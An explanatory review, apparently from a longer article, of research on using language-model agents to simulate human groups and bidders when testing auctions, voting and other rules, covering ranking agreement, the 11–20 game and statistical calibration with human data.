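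| Sentiment | Scored how positive each message was | Nearly all models were more positive than people |
| Word use | Counted words in psychological categories | Agents used fewer words of disagreement and more about reasoning and goals |

Bian and colleagues call the result a "Utopian illusion" and compare it to social desirability bias, the tendency of survey respondents to present themselves as better than they are.

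The world's workforce is a poor comparison for an English-language chatroom, since 40 percent of it works in farming, fishing or elementary jobs such as labouring. The human conversations were between pairs of paid strangers, who probably argue less than colleagues or neighbours do, so the agents' greater politeness is more striking. The researchers also tested groups of up to 32 agents with one small Llama model. The tone became steadily more positive as groups grew beyond five, but there were no human groups of that size to compare with.

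Training is a plausible cause. Bian and colleagues examined two collections of rated answers that developers use to train assistants, and found that the preferred answers were more positive and closer in meaning to the question. This is a correlation, since they didn't compare models trained with and without such ratings. The effect was weaker in OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's Reasoner, which are trained to reason at length before they answer.

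Agreeable agents don't necessarily make good decisions. The agents in the chatrooms had nothing to decide and nothing at stake, so the study measured how politely they behaved, not how well they judged. In the survival-task experiment by Pappu and colleagues, simulated teams did worse than their own expert because they compromised with members who knew less. Accidentally idealizing agents in this way can make a simulated group unlike people without improving its decisions.

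### How a good rule comes to look useless

A rule meant to counter a bias may look harmful in a simulated group that has little or none of the bias. Suppose a bias lowers a real group's score on some measure of success by 10 points. A new rule would remove half of that loss, but the time and trouble of following it would lower the score by 1 point. The real group would gain 4 points. If the bias lowers the simulated group's score by only 1 point, the same rule recovers half a point but still takes away 1, leaving the group half a point worse off. A designer who relies on the simulation would then drop a rule that would have helped the real group.

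In Lost at Sea, for example, hiding names cut peer-exclusion in human groups by 5.3 points. Peer-exclusion in Claude's groups was only 1.4 points with names visible, so no rule could have cut it by as much in the simulation.

Polite agents could mislead a designer in the same way. Members of a real committee may keep quiet for fear of offending the chair, and a secret ballot lets them dissent safely. Agents that rarely dissent would vote much the same in secret as in public, so the ballot would seem pointless. Polite agents can also make a bad rule look good. Requiring unanimity would seem to do little harm in a simulation whose agents soon agree, but one stubborn member of a real committee could block every decision. Bian and colleagues tested no voting rules, so these are predictions, but a designer could check them by trying both rules with a few human groups.

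### An idealised group as a benchmark

A defender of idealised simulation can reply that an idealised group can serve as a benchmark for how much a better rule could gain, and was never meant as a forecast. The optimal leader gap is a benchmark of this kind. It was about 0.7 of a correct answer for human groups with names visible, so no way of choosing a leader could have gained them more than that. If a proposed rule would cost more than that gain is worth, there is no need to test it.

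The experimenters calculated that benchmark from the participants' own scores, without any simulation. A benchmark taken from simulated agents is only useful if the agents are as able as the people they represent. Claude's agents were less able. Even the best agent in a typical group scored slightly below the average human participant, so a designer who took that score as the ideal would conclude that real groups had nothing to gain from choosing better leaders.

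Idealised participants can also show whether a poor result comes from the rules or from the people. Suppose two bidders' values for an object are drawn independently and uniformly from $0 to $100, and the seller, who has no use for the object, sets a minimum bid of $50. Both values are below $50 in a quarter of auctions, so the object goes unsold that often even with perfect play. A lower minimum could recover that loss, but better instructions for bidders couldn't. Any further loss among real bidders would come from imperfect play, and measuring it requires real bidders or a faithful simulation of them.

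This example needs only arithmetic. Simulated groups would be more useful for mechanisms too complicated to solve, but a designer can't easily tell whether the agents have played those as well as possible. If they haven't, their result understates what the rules allow. Real participants could still do at least that well, provided the agents had no knowledge or skill that real participants would lack.

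## The view that simulations can rank mechanisms without matching human errors

For a designer choosing between two auctions, it could be enough that simulated bidders play much worse in the same auction that people do. They may not need to make the same mistakes as people, or to play without mistakes. Shah and colleagues therefore test simulations on their mechanism ordering, here the ranking of auctions by how far bidders stray from good play. They find that several models produce nearly the same ranking as human bidders, despite making different errors.

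### Horton's simulated economic agents

The idea grew out of a broader proposal by the economist John Horton, one of Shah's co-authors. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) suggest using language models much as economists use *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues their goals rationally. Economists give this person money, information and preferences, then work out what they would do in a given situation. With a language model, which Horton and colleagues call *Homo silicus*, economists can simulate the situation instead of deducing the answer.

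The first version of the paper used GPT-3, and a February 2026 revision repeats the work with newer models. One experiment starts from an old survey in which 82 percent of people thought it unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 agents political outlooks ranging from socialist to libertarian, and varied the new price from $16 to $100. Right-leaning agents were more tolerant of the increases, and agents generally thought larger increases less fair. Neither variation was in the original survey, so these results are untested predictions about people.

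Another of their experiments suggests why a designer might trust the direction of a simulated effect more than its size. In a real online labour market, a minimum wage led employers to hire more experienced workers. Simulated employers, played by 43 models, did the same when hiring a dishwasher. The minimum wage raised the experience of the workers they hired by about one month when the prompt didn't mention typical pay, and by about three months when it did.

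Studies outside economics also find that simulations match the direction of human effects better than their size. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, gave models the same information as participants in a survey experiment on how accurate people think claims are. The models reproduced several effects in the right direction, but not consistently at the right size. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports the same pattern, and finds that the same simulation can overstate some effects and understate others.

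That last finding matters for ranking because a simulation can get the direction of each effect right and still rank the changes in the wrong order. Suppose one change to an auction would cut human errors by 10 points and another by 6, while a simulation shows cuts of 4 and 9. The simulation correctly shows that both changes help, but it ranks the less effective one first.

### Rebuilding the human results

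To compare auctions, Shah and colleagues needed to know how far people stray from good play in each one. Most published experiments report summaries, such as the share of bids above value, rather than individual bids, so the researchers generated artificial human bids that fit the summaries.

Shah and colleagues assumed that every bid is at, above or below a benchmark. The benchmark is the bidder's value in second-price and clock auctions, and the equilibrium bid in first-price auctions. In a second-price experiment that Li published in 2017, for example, about 50 percent of bids were at value, 40 percent above and 10 percent below. Shah and colleagues set the size of the overbids so that bids averaged 1.08 times value, as in Li's experiment, and had a computer draw bids from this mixture.

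They then scored human and simulated bids by the scaled mean absolute deviation, or SMAD:

SMAD = 100 × (average of |b − b\*|) ÷ (average of b\*)

Here b is a bid and b\* is that bidder's benchmark. Suppose three bidders in a second-price auction have values of $10, $20 and $30, and bid $9, $22 and $30. Their errors are $1, $2 and $0, or $1 on average. The average benchmark is $20, so the SMAD is 5 percent. It would also be 5 percent if the second bidder had bid $18, because overbids and underbids of the same size count equally.

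Published summaries are often rounded, so "about 50 percent" might mean 45 or 55. Shah and colleagues redrew the human figures 2,000 times within limits like these to get a range for each auction. In every redraw, people did worse in first-price than in second-price auctions, and better in an open clock auction, where bidders learn when others leave, than in a sealed-bid auction. In 92.6 percent of redraws, they also did better in a closed clock auction, which hides departures, than in a sealed-bid auction.

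### Size, direction and order

The table gives the SMAD in percent for people and five models: GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google and Llama 3 8B from Meta. In the auctions with related values, part of each bidder's value is common to the whole group, so high values tend to occur together. In the auctions with a common value, the object is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a rough estimate of its worth. A dash means the simulation produced eight or fewer usable bids.

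| Auction | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Closed clock, related values | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |
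| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |

Shah and colleagues make three comparisons, each less demanding than the one before. The first compares the size of the models' errors with the size of human errors, and the models fail it. Excluding the two common-value auctions, which have no human ranges, no model's errors fall within the human range in more than two of the remaining five auctions.

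The second comparison is the direction of the errors. In Kagel and Levin's second-price experiment, 67 percent of human bids were above value and only 6 percent below. Shah and colleagues set aside bids within 2 percent of value and found that 81 percent of GPT-4o's remaining bids were too low, as were all of Gemini's. Only Claude's were mostly too high. In first-price auctions, people and all three models tended to bid above equilibrium.

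GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini do much better on the third comparison, the order of the mechanisms. All three strayed further in first-price than in second-price auctions, as people do, and did better in clock auctions wherever there were enough bids to tell. All five models also did worse in first-price than in second-price auctions when the object had a common value. Common-value auctions are hard because the bidder with the most optimistic estimate usually wins, and so tends to overpay. This problem, known as the winner's curse, gets worse as more bidders join. In first-price auctions, GPT-4o's winners lost $2.54 on average with four bidders and $5.55 with seven. In an experiment by Kagel and Levin, human winners lost about $1.68 and $3.68.

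### How much agreement is 0.60?

Shah and colleagues summarise the agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair at a time. It equals 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. They use the five auctions without a common value, because the common-value scores are on a different scale. From hardest to easiest, the rankings are:

| Rank | People | GPT-4o |
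|---|---|---|
| 1 | First-price | First-price |
| 2 | Second-price, related values | Second-price, related values |
| 3 | Closed clock | Second-price |
| 4 | Second-price | Open clock |
| 5 | Open clock | Closed clock |

Five auctions make ten pairs. The rankings order eight pairs the same way and differ on two: closed clock versus second-price, and closed clock versus open clock. Tau is therefore (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.60. Tau is 0.67 for Claude and Gemini, which had enough bids in only four auctions.

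GPT-4o's result may be slightly better than it looks. The human scores for the closed clock and the second-price auction are 5.8 and 5.6, too close for the data to show which is harder. If the true order is the reverse, GPT-4o's tau rises to 0.80.

But the comparison covers only five auctions. Of the 120 possible ways to rank them, 14 agree with the human ranking on at least eight pairs, so a random ranking would do at least as well as GPT-4o about 12 percent of the time. Shah and colleagues report that tau stayed positive in every redraw, so noise in the bids is unlikely to have produced the agreement, but the redraws don't test whether it would hold for other auctions.

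### The same order from a bidder who ignores the rules

The first-price result has a simpler explanation than shared difficulty. GPT-4o tends to bid below value under either auction rule, which is sensible in a first-price auction but a mistake in a second-price one. *Engineering Simplicity*, a companion paper (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), reports that GPT-4o bid 82 percent of its value on average in first-price auctions and 88 percent in second-price auctions. Under each rule, about two-thirds of its written plans included an intention to bid below value.

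Consider a bidder who ignores the rules and always bids the same share of their value. Equilibrium in a first-price auction is two-thirds of value with three bidders and four-fifths with five. The bidder's SMAD would be:

| Share of value bid | First-price, 3 bidders | First-price, 5 bidders | Second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 33% | 44% | 55% |
| 85% | 28% | 6% | 15% |
| 95% | 43% | 19% | 5% |
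| 100% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

With three bidders, anyone who always bids more than 80 percent of their value will appear to find first-price auctions harder. GPT-4o comes close to this pattern. The table also explains Llama's scores, which reverse the human order. A bidder who always offers 45 percent of their value scores 33 and 55 percent, close to Llama's 38 and 55.

The number of bidders matters because Shah and colleagues simulated auctions with three, while the human scores for these two auctions come from groups of five. If GPT-4o kept bidding 82 percent of its value in a five-bidder first-price auction, its average bid would be only about 2 percent above equilibrium. Its average second-price bid would still be 12 percent below equilibrium, so the order of the two auctions could well reverse. This isn't certain, because SMAD also counts scatter around the average, and GPT-4o might bid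 higher against more rivals. A five-bidder simulation would settle the question and be easy to run.

Shah and colleagues explain that the human first-price score of 24.8 percent comes from treating bids as roughly equal to value, which with five bidders gives a score of 25 percent, as in the last row. Yet they also report that about a third of the human bids that missed equilibrium were below it, which could hardly happen if bids were that high. The ranking probably still holds, since even half of 24.8 percent would be well above the second-price score. But the close match with Claude's 24.1 percent and GPT-4o's 27.6 percent means little, because the human score is based on bids close to full value in groups of five, while the models bid well below value in groups of three.

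Third-price auctions offer a further check. The highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid, so the equilibrium bid is above the bidder's value. It is twice the value with three bidders and four-thirds of it with five. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o bid only 88 percent of its value, which is 56 percent too low with three bidders and 34 percent too low with five. Either error would make this its hardest private-value auction. The human score is 7.7 percent, much better than in first-price auctions. Shah and colleagues leave third-price auctions out of the ranking because the human data come from groups of five, but their human data for the other two sealed-bid auctions from Kagel and Levin also come from groups of five. Including third-price auctions would lower GPT-4o's tau from 0.60 to about 0.47.

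Shah and colleagues claim only that the orders match, not that people and models err for the same reason. But if the match comes from the models' tendency to bid a little below value, it will hold only for auctions where that tendency produces the human order, and the third-price auction doesn't seem to be one of them.

### Clocks and clock framing

A fixed habit explains the clock results less well. GPT-4o bid clearly below its value in sealed-bid auctions, but stayed in clock auctions until the price had almost reached that value. Zhu and colleagues found that four models did better in clock auctions, including GPT-4o, whose average underbid fell from $3.30 to $0.50. Gemma 3's fell from $5.30 to $0.30. These models seem to play better when an auction consists of a series of simple choices.

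Shah and colleagues used this result to make a prediction. If a clock helps both people and models, describing a sealed-bid auction as a clock might help the models too, since a similar change had helped people. They kept the second-price rules but told the bidders to treat a bid as the price at which they would automatically leave a rising clock. They ran this test on their three main models and on Gemma:

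| Model | SMAD, usual description | SMAD, clock description | Bids within 2% of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 6.2% | 28% → 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.1% | 7.1% | 28% → 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 9.3% | 62% → 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.3% | 13.5% | 6% → 22% |

The new description helped three of the four models, as measured by SMAD. The exception was Gemini, whose errors nearly doubled. Shah and colleagues say this is expected because Gemini was already bidding close to its value and had little room to improve, but that would explain no change rather than larger errors. Claude's improvement is also doubtful. Its average error fell slightly, but far fewer of its bids were truthful, and the human finding was about truthful bidding. Measured by truthful bidding, the description helped two models and harmed two. Zhu and colleagues, who pooled the four models, found no significant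 effect on bids.

The human experiment also shows that clocks help people in a different way. In *Obviousness around the clock* (2021), Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated Li's experiment and added three versions between the sealed bid and the full clock auction, introducing the clock's features one at a time. In the first version, bidders submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock run. In the second, they made their choices live as the price rose, and in the third, they also learned when others dropped out. Watching the clock and learning about dropouts both made a clear difference, but they found no significant effect from bidding live. FORRT's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of Li's experiment and its outcome as mixed.

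Live bidding seems to make a large difference for GPT-4o. Its SMAD was 6.2 percent with the clock description and 0.5 percent in a live clock auction that hid dropouts, although the two figures come from separate experiments. The ranking is supposed to help a designer choose between two designs, such as keeping a clock that bidders see after they submit sealed bids or switching to live bidding. GPT-4o's results suggest that switching would bring a large improvement, but the human experiment found no significant one.

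In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people discover truthful bidding by learning from feedback. The simulated bidders had no feedback. When Shah and colleagues gave GPT-4o bidders the results of earlier auctions, the bidders didn't improve over 15 rounds. Their second-price errors averaged 12.8 percent in the first five rounds and 14.5 percent in the last five, a difference that could be due to chance. A designer who relies on simulations to compare rules that people will use repeatedly might therefore miss much of what makes one rule easier than another.

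### The closing-rule test

Shah and colleagues also tested a rule from online marketplaces. On eBay, a bidder enters a maximum and the site raises the bid only as far as needed to stay ahead. The auction closes at a fixed time, and many people wait until the last moment so that rivals can't respond. Early Amazon auctions ran longer if someone bid near the end, and far fewer people waited.

In the simulation, three GPT-4o bidders could raise their maximum over ten periods. Under a fixed close, the winner made the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions (63 percent). When a late change of leader extended the auction, this happened in 2 of 30 (7 percent). The difference is much too large to be chance, and it is in the same direction as on the two websites.

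This result provides less evidence about human error than the others do. Waiting for a fixed close can be a sensible way to keep rivals from responding, and the extension removes most of that advantage. A bidder with no human weaknesses might behave the same way, so the test mainly shows that GPT-4o can respond to an incentive. The contrast between eBay and Amazon is also well known, and Horton and colleagues warn that models may repeat published findings they have memorised, so a less familiar closing rule would be a better test.

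### When models play too well

Simulated bidders can rank mechanisms by error only if they make errors. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, had a SMAD of 0.1 percent in first-price auctions and 0.2 percent in second-price auctions. This reverses the human order, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. In the clock auctions, the model stated the best strategy instead of going through the individual steps, so the researchers recorded no bids.

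Newer models have mostly behaved like GPT-5-mini. When Zhu and colleagues tested it alongside GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in second-price auctions with values of up to $49, the average error under the ordinary rules was 3 cents. Something similar may happen in other games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 studies comparing language models with people in strategic games, cites a study on dividing a sum of money. In that study, agents that reasoned better came closer to the theoretical solution and behaved less like people.

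Shah and colleagues reply that a model can play well without resembling people, so a better player may be a worse simulator. They recommend first checking whether a model reproduces the rankings already known from human play, and using it on new auctions only if it does. That test would rule out GPT-5-mini for most private-value auctions. The model could still be useful for common-value auctions, because it made substantial errors there and got the ranking right.

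The check is sensible, but if a designer keeps only the models that reproduce known rankings, their agreement on those rankings is not new evidence. The models have to be right about other cases, and so far Shah and colleagues have tried two, the clock description and the closing rule. The suitable models are also old, and companies eventually withdraw old models.

Researchers can also ask a capable model to make mistakes. When Horton and colleagues had models put a price on simple lotteries, the stronger ones mostly gave the mathematically correct answer. When told they were very bad at maths, these models made errors much like people's, such as overvaluing small chances of winning. But when Zhu and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku to enjoy risk, it overbid by an average of $8.40 in a second-price auction, where a taste for risk gives no reason to overbid. If a prompt can produce errors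 of almost any size, the ranking of auctions may depend more on the prompt than on the auctions themselves.

### Screening before human trials

Shah and colleagues propose using simulations to screen designs before testing them on people. A designer would run several models on each design, trust a ranking more when the models agree on it, and test the most promising designs in a human experiment. Only the experiment would measure the size and direction of people's errors. Screening this way could save a lot of money, since the GPT-4o simulations cost less than $400 and the researchers estimate that a comparable human study would cost about $15,000. They don't claim that the method works for voting or matching, where nobody has yet made the same comparison between simulations and people.

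Screening mechanisms by difficulty suits a designer who wants rules people can follow. It is less useful to a seller, because the auction people play worst can also raise the most money.

A screen must also show when two designs are equally good, and simulations tend to be bad at this. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compared simulated participants with people across 15 social science studies. Four comparison models each detected 29 to 31 of the effects that people showed, but correctly found no effect in only 2 to 5 of the cases where people showed none. Chiron, the paper's own model, correctly found no effect in 14 of those cases, but detected only 20 of the effects that people showed.

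Simulations can exaggerate the difference between two rules partly because simulated participants are too alike. Researchers often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the spread within each group. If simulated people vary a quarter as much as real ones, the same difference in averages looks four times as large. A simulation may therefore show a clear winner between two rules under which people would do equally well.

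In an earlier auction experiment, telling people in a second-price auction that their rivals' highest bid sets a "price to win" had no reliable effect on their bids. Shah and colleagues left this description out because an effect of zero predicts no order. But a designer would want to know whether the models also show no effect. When Zhu and colleagues tried similar wording on the four older models, they found no clear change, as with humans. Among the newer models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini weren't affected either, but Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding exactly its value to missing it by $8.70 on average. In many of its plans, it calculated the equilibrium for a first-price auction instead. A designer who used only Sonnet 5 would have rejected a harmless description. Using several models would at least have shown that they disagreed.

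Hullman and colleagues conclude that simulated rankings are coarser than they look. A simulation might reliably separate the best few designs from the worst few but not order those in between. Only human data can show how coarse the rankings are in a particular field, so they suggest that researchers publish their simulated results alongside the human results that follow.

Even then, human trials would expose bad designs that passed the simulated screening, but not good designs that it wrongly excluded, because those would never be tested. A designer could guard against this by including a few rejected designs, chosen at random, in the human trial. If people do as well under those as under the designs that passed, the simulations aren't screening out worse designs.

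## The view that simulated groups are not evidence without human groups

Using simulations to screen designs assumes that the results are some evidence about people before any human group has tried the rules. Critics dispute this to different degrees. The psychologist M. J. Crockett and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri warn against replacing human participants with models. Hullman and colleagues would let researchers simulate freely to look for ideas, but would not count the results as evidence about people until researchers have corrected them with human data.

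### The case against substitution

Psychologists have mostly studied people from rich Western countries, often with artificial tasks. Crockett and Messeri (2025), in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, argue that simulated participants could make this problem worse, even though a researcher can ask a model to play someone of any age or nationality. Researchers would keep the same narrow methods and fall for "illusions of generalizability", believing that their findings apply more widely than they do.

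If a designer tests an auction on agents playing bidders from 25 countries and gets the same result each time, the evidence is narrower than it looks, because all 25 results come from one model. That model may have learned about some of those countries mainly from what foreigners wrote.

An earlier article by the same two researchers, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), also warns that researchers who search for ideas by simulation may believe they have covered every possibility when they have covered only those a model can simulate. As an example, Hullman and colleagues suggest that models should predict people's reactions to a written message better than their reactions to a tone of voice or a gesture. Sealed bids and ranked ballots are easier to put in a prompt than haggling and face-to-face meetings. A designer who relies on simulation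 might therefore keep refining a bid form or a ballot and never find out that a meeting would have worked better.

This argument concerns what researchers choose to study, so better models would not fully answer it. In an interview with Scientific American, Crockett and Messeri describe the danger as "producing more while understanding less". Their warning is a prediction about researchers' habits, though, and other cheap methods carry the same risk. Hullman and colleagues note that online recruitment may already have narrowed social science towards questions that suit a survey.

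### The 11–20 game

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) makes a more direct case with a two-player game. Each player asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. A request therefore shows roughly how many steps ahead the player has thought.

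Gao and colleagues ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta 1,000 times each and compared them with the 108 people in the original experiment. People typically asked for 17, while most of the advanced models asked for 19 or 20. The models weren't closer to equilibrium play either, in which players ask for 15 or 16 half the time and for 19 or 20 only 15 percent of the time.

The original experimenters had also tried two changes to the rules, which makes the game a small test of whether models respond to a new mechanism as people do:

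| Change to the rules | People | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for 20 also wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11 | Chose 19 more often and thought fewer steps ahead | No change | Chose 19 more often but thought more steps ahead | Moved towards 12 |
| Any request below 20 gives up the same fixed amount | No significant change | No change | Marked change | Marked change |

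GPT-4 and Opus matched people in the second row, but only because the models responded to neither change. A designer who checked only that row would have gained false confidence in them.

The models' answers also depended on details that shouldn't matter. GPT-4's answers reflected fewer steps of reasoning in Chinese than in English, and GPT-3.5's answers changed when it was told to act as a human or a rational player. Most attempts to make the models answer more like humans failed, and so did Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on a large collection of human experiments. The only success was a version of GPT-4o that Gao and colleagues had trained on the human results themselves.

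These models date from early 2024 and companies have long since replaced them, so the particular errors are weak evidence about current models. The variety of the errors is more worrying, because a designer can't allow for an error that changes with the language of the prompt.

Gao and colleagues trace the failures to a basic difference between models, which learn to predict text, and people, whose thinking reflects bodily experience and the need to survive. This difference weakens the case for extrapolating from one task to another, though it doesn't prove that models and people will choose differently. When people handle one task in a familiar way, we have some reason to expect familiar behaviour in a related task, because they share a common nature. Models, by contrast, can pass one test of a concept and fail another that any human who understood the concept would find easy, as Hullman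 and colleagues point out.

### Portrayals by outsiders

Simulated people can also misrepresent their assigned social groups. In a study that Hullman and colleagues review, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer questions as members of particular groups, including questions about what it is like to be a member. The models' answers tended to be closer to what outsiders expected members to say than to what members said. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that models were less consistent when playing people whose views didn't fit the stereotype, such as a conservative who welcomes immigration.

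This matters for any rule meant to change how particular people take part. Suppose a committee wants more women to stand for chair, and its designer tests several nomination rules on simulated members. If the simulated women are as reluctant as outsiders imagine women to be, the test shows which rule would overcome a stereotype. Models are also least consistent when simulating people whose views don't fit their background, and these people may be the swing voters who decide an election.

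The evidence concerns agents with a stated identity, so it says little about the auction simulations of Shah and colleagues, whose bidders had none.

### Why past agreement is not enough

Hullman and colleagues accept that models often resemble people, but they object to the common practice of showing that a model reproduces some human results and then using it to study related questions without human data. For example, one team found that models reproduced several known patterns in games of trust, and proposed using the models to study trust more broadly.

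The largest test they cite is by Cui, Li and Zhou (2025), who reran 156 randomly selected psychology and management experiments with language models. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people.

The second figure makes the first uninformative. Suppose a designer simulates 100 changes to a rule, of which 20 would really affect people. At these rates, the simulation would report an effect for 16 of those 20 and for 66 of the other 80. Only 16 of the 82 reported effects would be real. That is about 20 percent, the same share as among the original 100 changes, so the simulation would not have helped the designer identify which changes affect people.

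That is close to a worst case, because the two figures are the highest for any model and may not come from the same one. Some of the effects that were not significant in people may also be real but too small for the original study to detect. A designer could also look at the size of each simulated effect instead of whether it is significant. The correlation between simulated and human effect sizes was about 0.5 across the 156 experiments and 0.85 across another set of 70, although the simulated effects were too large on average. Results were worse for sensitive topics such as race and gender, where the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77 to 42 percent.

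Even a very accurate simulation can mislead if its errors differ between the rules being compared. Suppose groups would elect their ablest member 60 percent of the time under either of two voting rules, but a simulation estimates 63 percent for one and 57 percent for the other. Each estimate is off by only three points and the errors average to zero, yet the simulation shows a six-point advantage that doesn't exist. In a demonstration by Egami and colleagues, model predictions that were 90 percent accurate biased an estimated relationship by roughly 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

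To rule this out, a researcher would have to show that the model's errors don't vary with anything the analysis compares, and Hullman and colleagues observe that anyone who knew that would no longer need the simulation.

Running more agents doesn't reduce a model's systematic error. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes estimating that error first and abandoning the simulation if the error is at least as large as the effect of interest. If the error is smaller, the required sample grows quickly as the error approaches the size of the effect. Assuming that people and agents vary equally, the simulation needs four times as many participants as a human study if the error could be half the size of the effect, and 100 times as many if it could be nine-tenths.

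This procedure protects against missing a real effect, but it is less useful against finding a false one, because with enough agents even a tiny difference in a model's error between two rules will become statistically significant.

### Exploration and confirmation

Hullman and colleagues therefore distinguish between exploratory research, which looks for claims worth testing, and confirmatory research, which tests them. They think simulation suits exploration because a human study follows. A researcher could use it to rank designs, find confusing instructions, check that a planned analysis handles odd data, or decide which published findings most need repeating.

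Exploratory pilot studies with people are usually small, so many of the effects that look significant in them are due to chance. A large simulation removes most of that noise but adds systematic error.

Replacing human groups with simulated ones is riskiest when the true effects are small. Manning and colleagues simulated four social situations, including an auction and two people bargaining over a mug, and examined 12 possible causal effects. The simulations got the direction right for 10, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller effects. A designer choosing between sensible versions of the same rule will often be looking for small effects.

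### How statistical calibration works

Statistical calibration lets simulated groups contribute to confirmatory research by using results from human groups to correct the simulated results. Suppose a designer wants to know what share of its money an average group will put into a common fund under a new rule. The designer recruits 50 groups at random from the population of interest and runs them under the rule. For each human group, a model simulates a group whose members have the same characteristics. The designer also simulates 5,000 other groups, drawing their members' characteristics from the same population.

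Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the basic formula:

corrected estimate = (1/N) Σ f̃ + (1/n) Σ (Y − f)

The first term is the average result of the N additional simulated groups. The second term is the average difference between a human group's result, Y, and its simulated counterpart's result, f, across the n groups that have both.

Suppose the 5,000 simulated groups contribute 0.70 of their money on average. In the 50 shared cases, people contribute 0.58 on average and agents 0.68, so people contribute 0.10 less. The corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60.

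The designer could have ignored the simulation and reported 0.58. The correction raises this estimate because the agents in the 50 shared cases contributed 0.02 less than simulated groups generally do, which suggests that the 50 human groups also happened to be slightly less cooperative than average.

The model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If it made every simulated group contribute 0.10 more, both simulated averages would rise by 0.10 and the corrected estimate would still be 0.60. But the shared and additional groups must come from the same population, and the model must not have learned from the human results it is predicting. The designer must also simulate both sets in the same way. This rules out giving agents transcripts of real discussions, as in the Lost at Sea election, because none exist for the 5,000 additional groups.

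Under these conditions the estimate is unbiased, at least in large samples, so it would be right on average if the designer repeated the study many times. Hullman and colleagues warn that any single sample can still give a misleading correction.

### How many human groups it saves

The basic formula can make an estimate worse. If the agents' results are only loosely related to people's, the correction adds noise. Chen and colleagues describe an improved version that starts from the human average and gives the simulation a weight, λ:

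corrected estimate = human average + λ × (average of additional simulated groups − average of shared simulated groups)

A weight of 1 gives the basic formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. The best weight depends on the correlation between human and simulated results. With that weight and plenty of simulated groups, n human groups give about the same precision as n ÷ (1 − correlation²) human groups would without the simulation. The table shows how many human groups alone would match the precision of 50 human groups plus the simulation, assuming that people and agents vary equally.

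| Correlation | Weight of 1 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 36 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 67 |
| 0.7 | 83 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 250 | 263 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the basic formula gains nothing, and below that it throws information away. (With exactly 5,000 simulated groups instead of an unlimited number, the last column would show 66 at 0.5 and 253 at 0.9.)

The correlation measures whether the model distinguishes between groups under the same rule. Simulated groups that contribute far too much can still be very useful if the most generous ones are copies of the most generous human groups. A simulation that doesn't predict which groups will give more is useless for calibration, even if its average is exactly right. The uniformity of simulated people is therefore a problem here too, because agents that all behave alike can't show much about how human groups differ.

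Adding simulated data to human data has so far improved precision only slightly. In a study cited by Hullman and colleagues, Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 percent. By Chen and colleagues' formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Krsteski and colleagues found gains of up to 14 percent on two large social surveys. At that rate, adding simulated groups to 50 human groups would give the precision of 57 human groups.

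Better models may raise these figures, but the same person often answers the same question differently on different days, and no model can predict that variation.

Rare outcomes are especially difficult. Chen and colleagues tried the method on skin images, of which 1.8 percent showed melanoma. Their best model was quite good at telling diseased from healthy images, but reduced the number of expert diagnoses needed only from 1,334 to 1,296. A designer estimating how often a voting rule leads to deadlock might gain as little, even from a model that is good at identifying the groups most at risk.

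The formulas also work with any prediction, so a language model's predictions have to beat simpler ones. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a study of blood pressure needed 187 patients without predictions. A prediction based on age alone cut this to 149, and the best model using five characteristics cut it only slightly further, to 142. In a laboratory auction, the experimenter can calculate the equilibrium price in advance at no cost, and that calculation may predict which auctions will raise the most money nearly as well as simulated bidders do.

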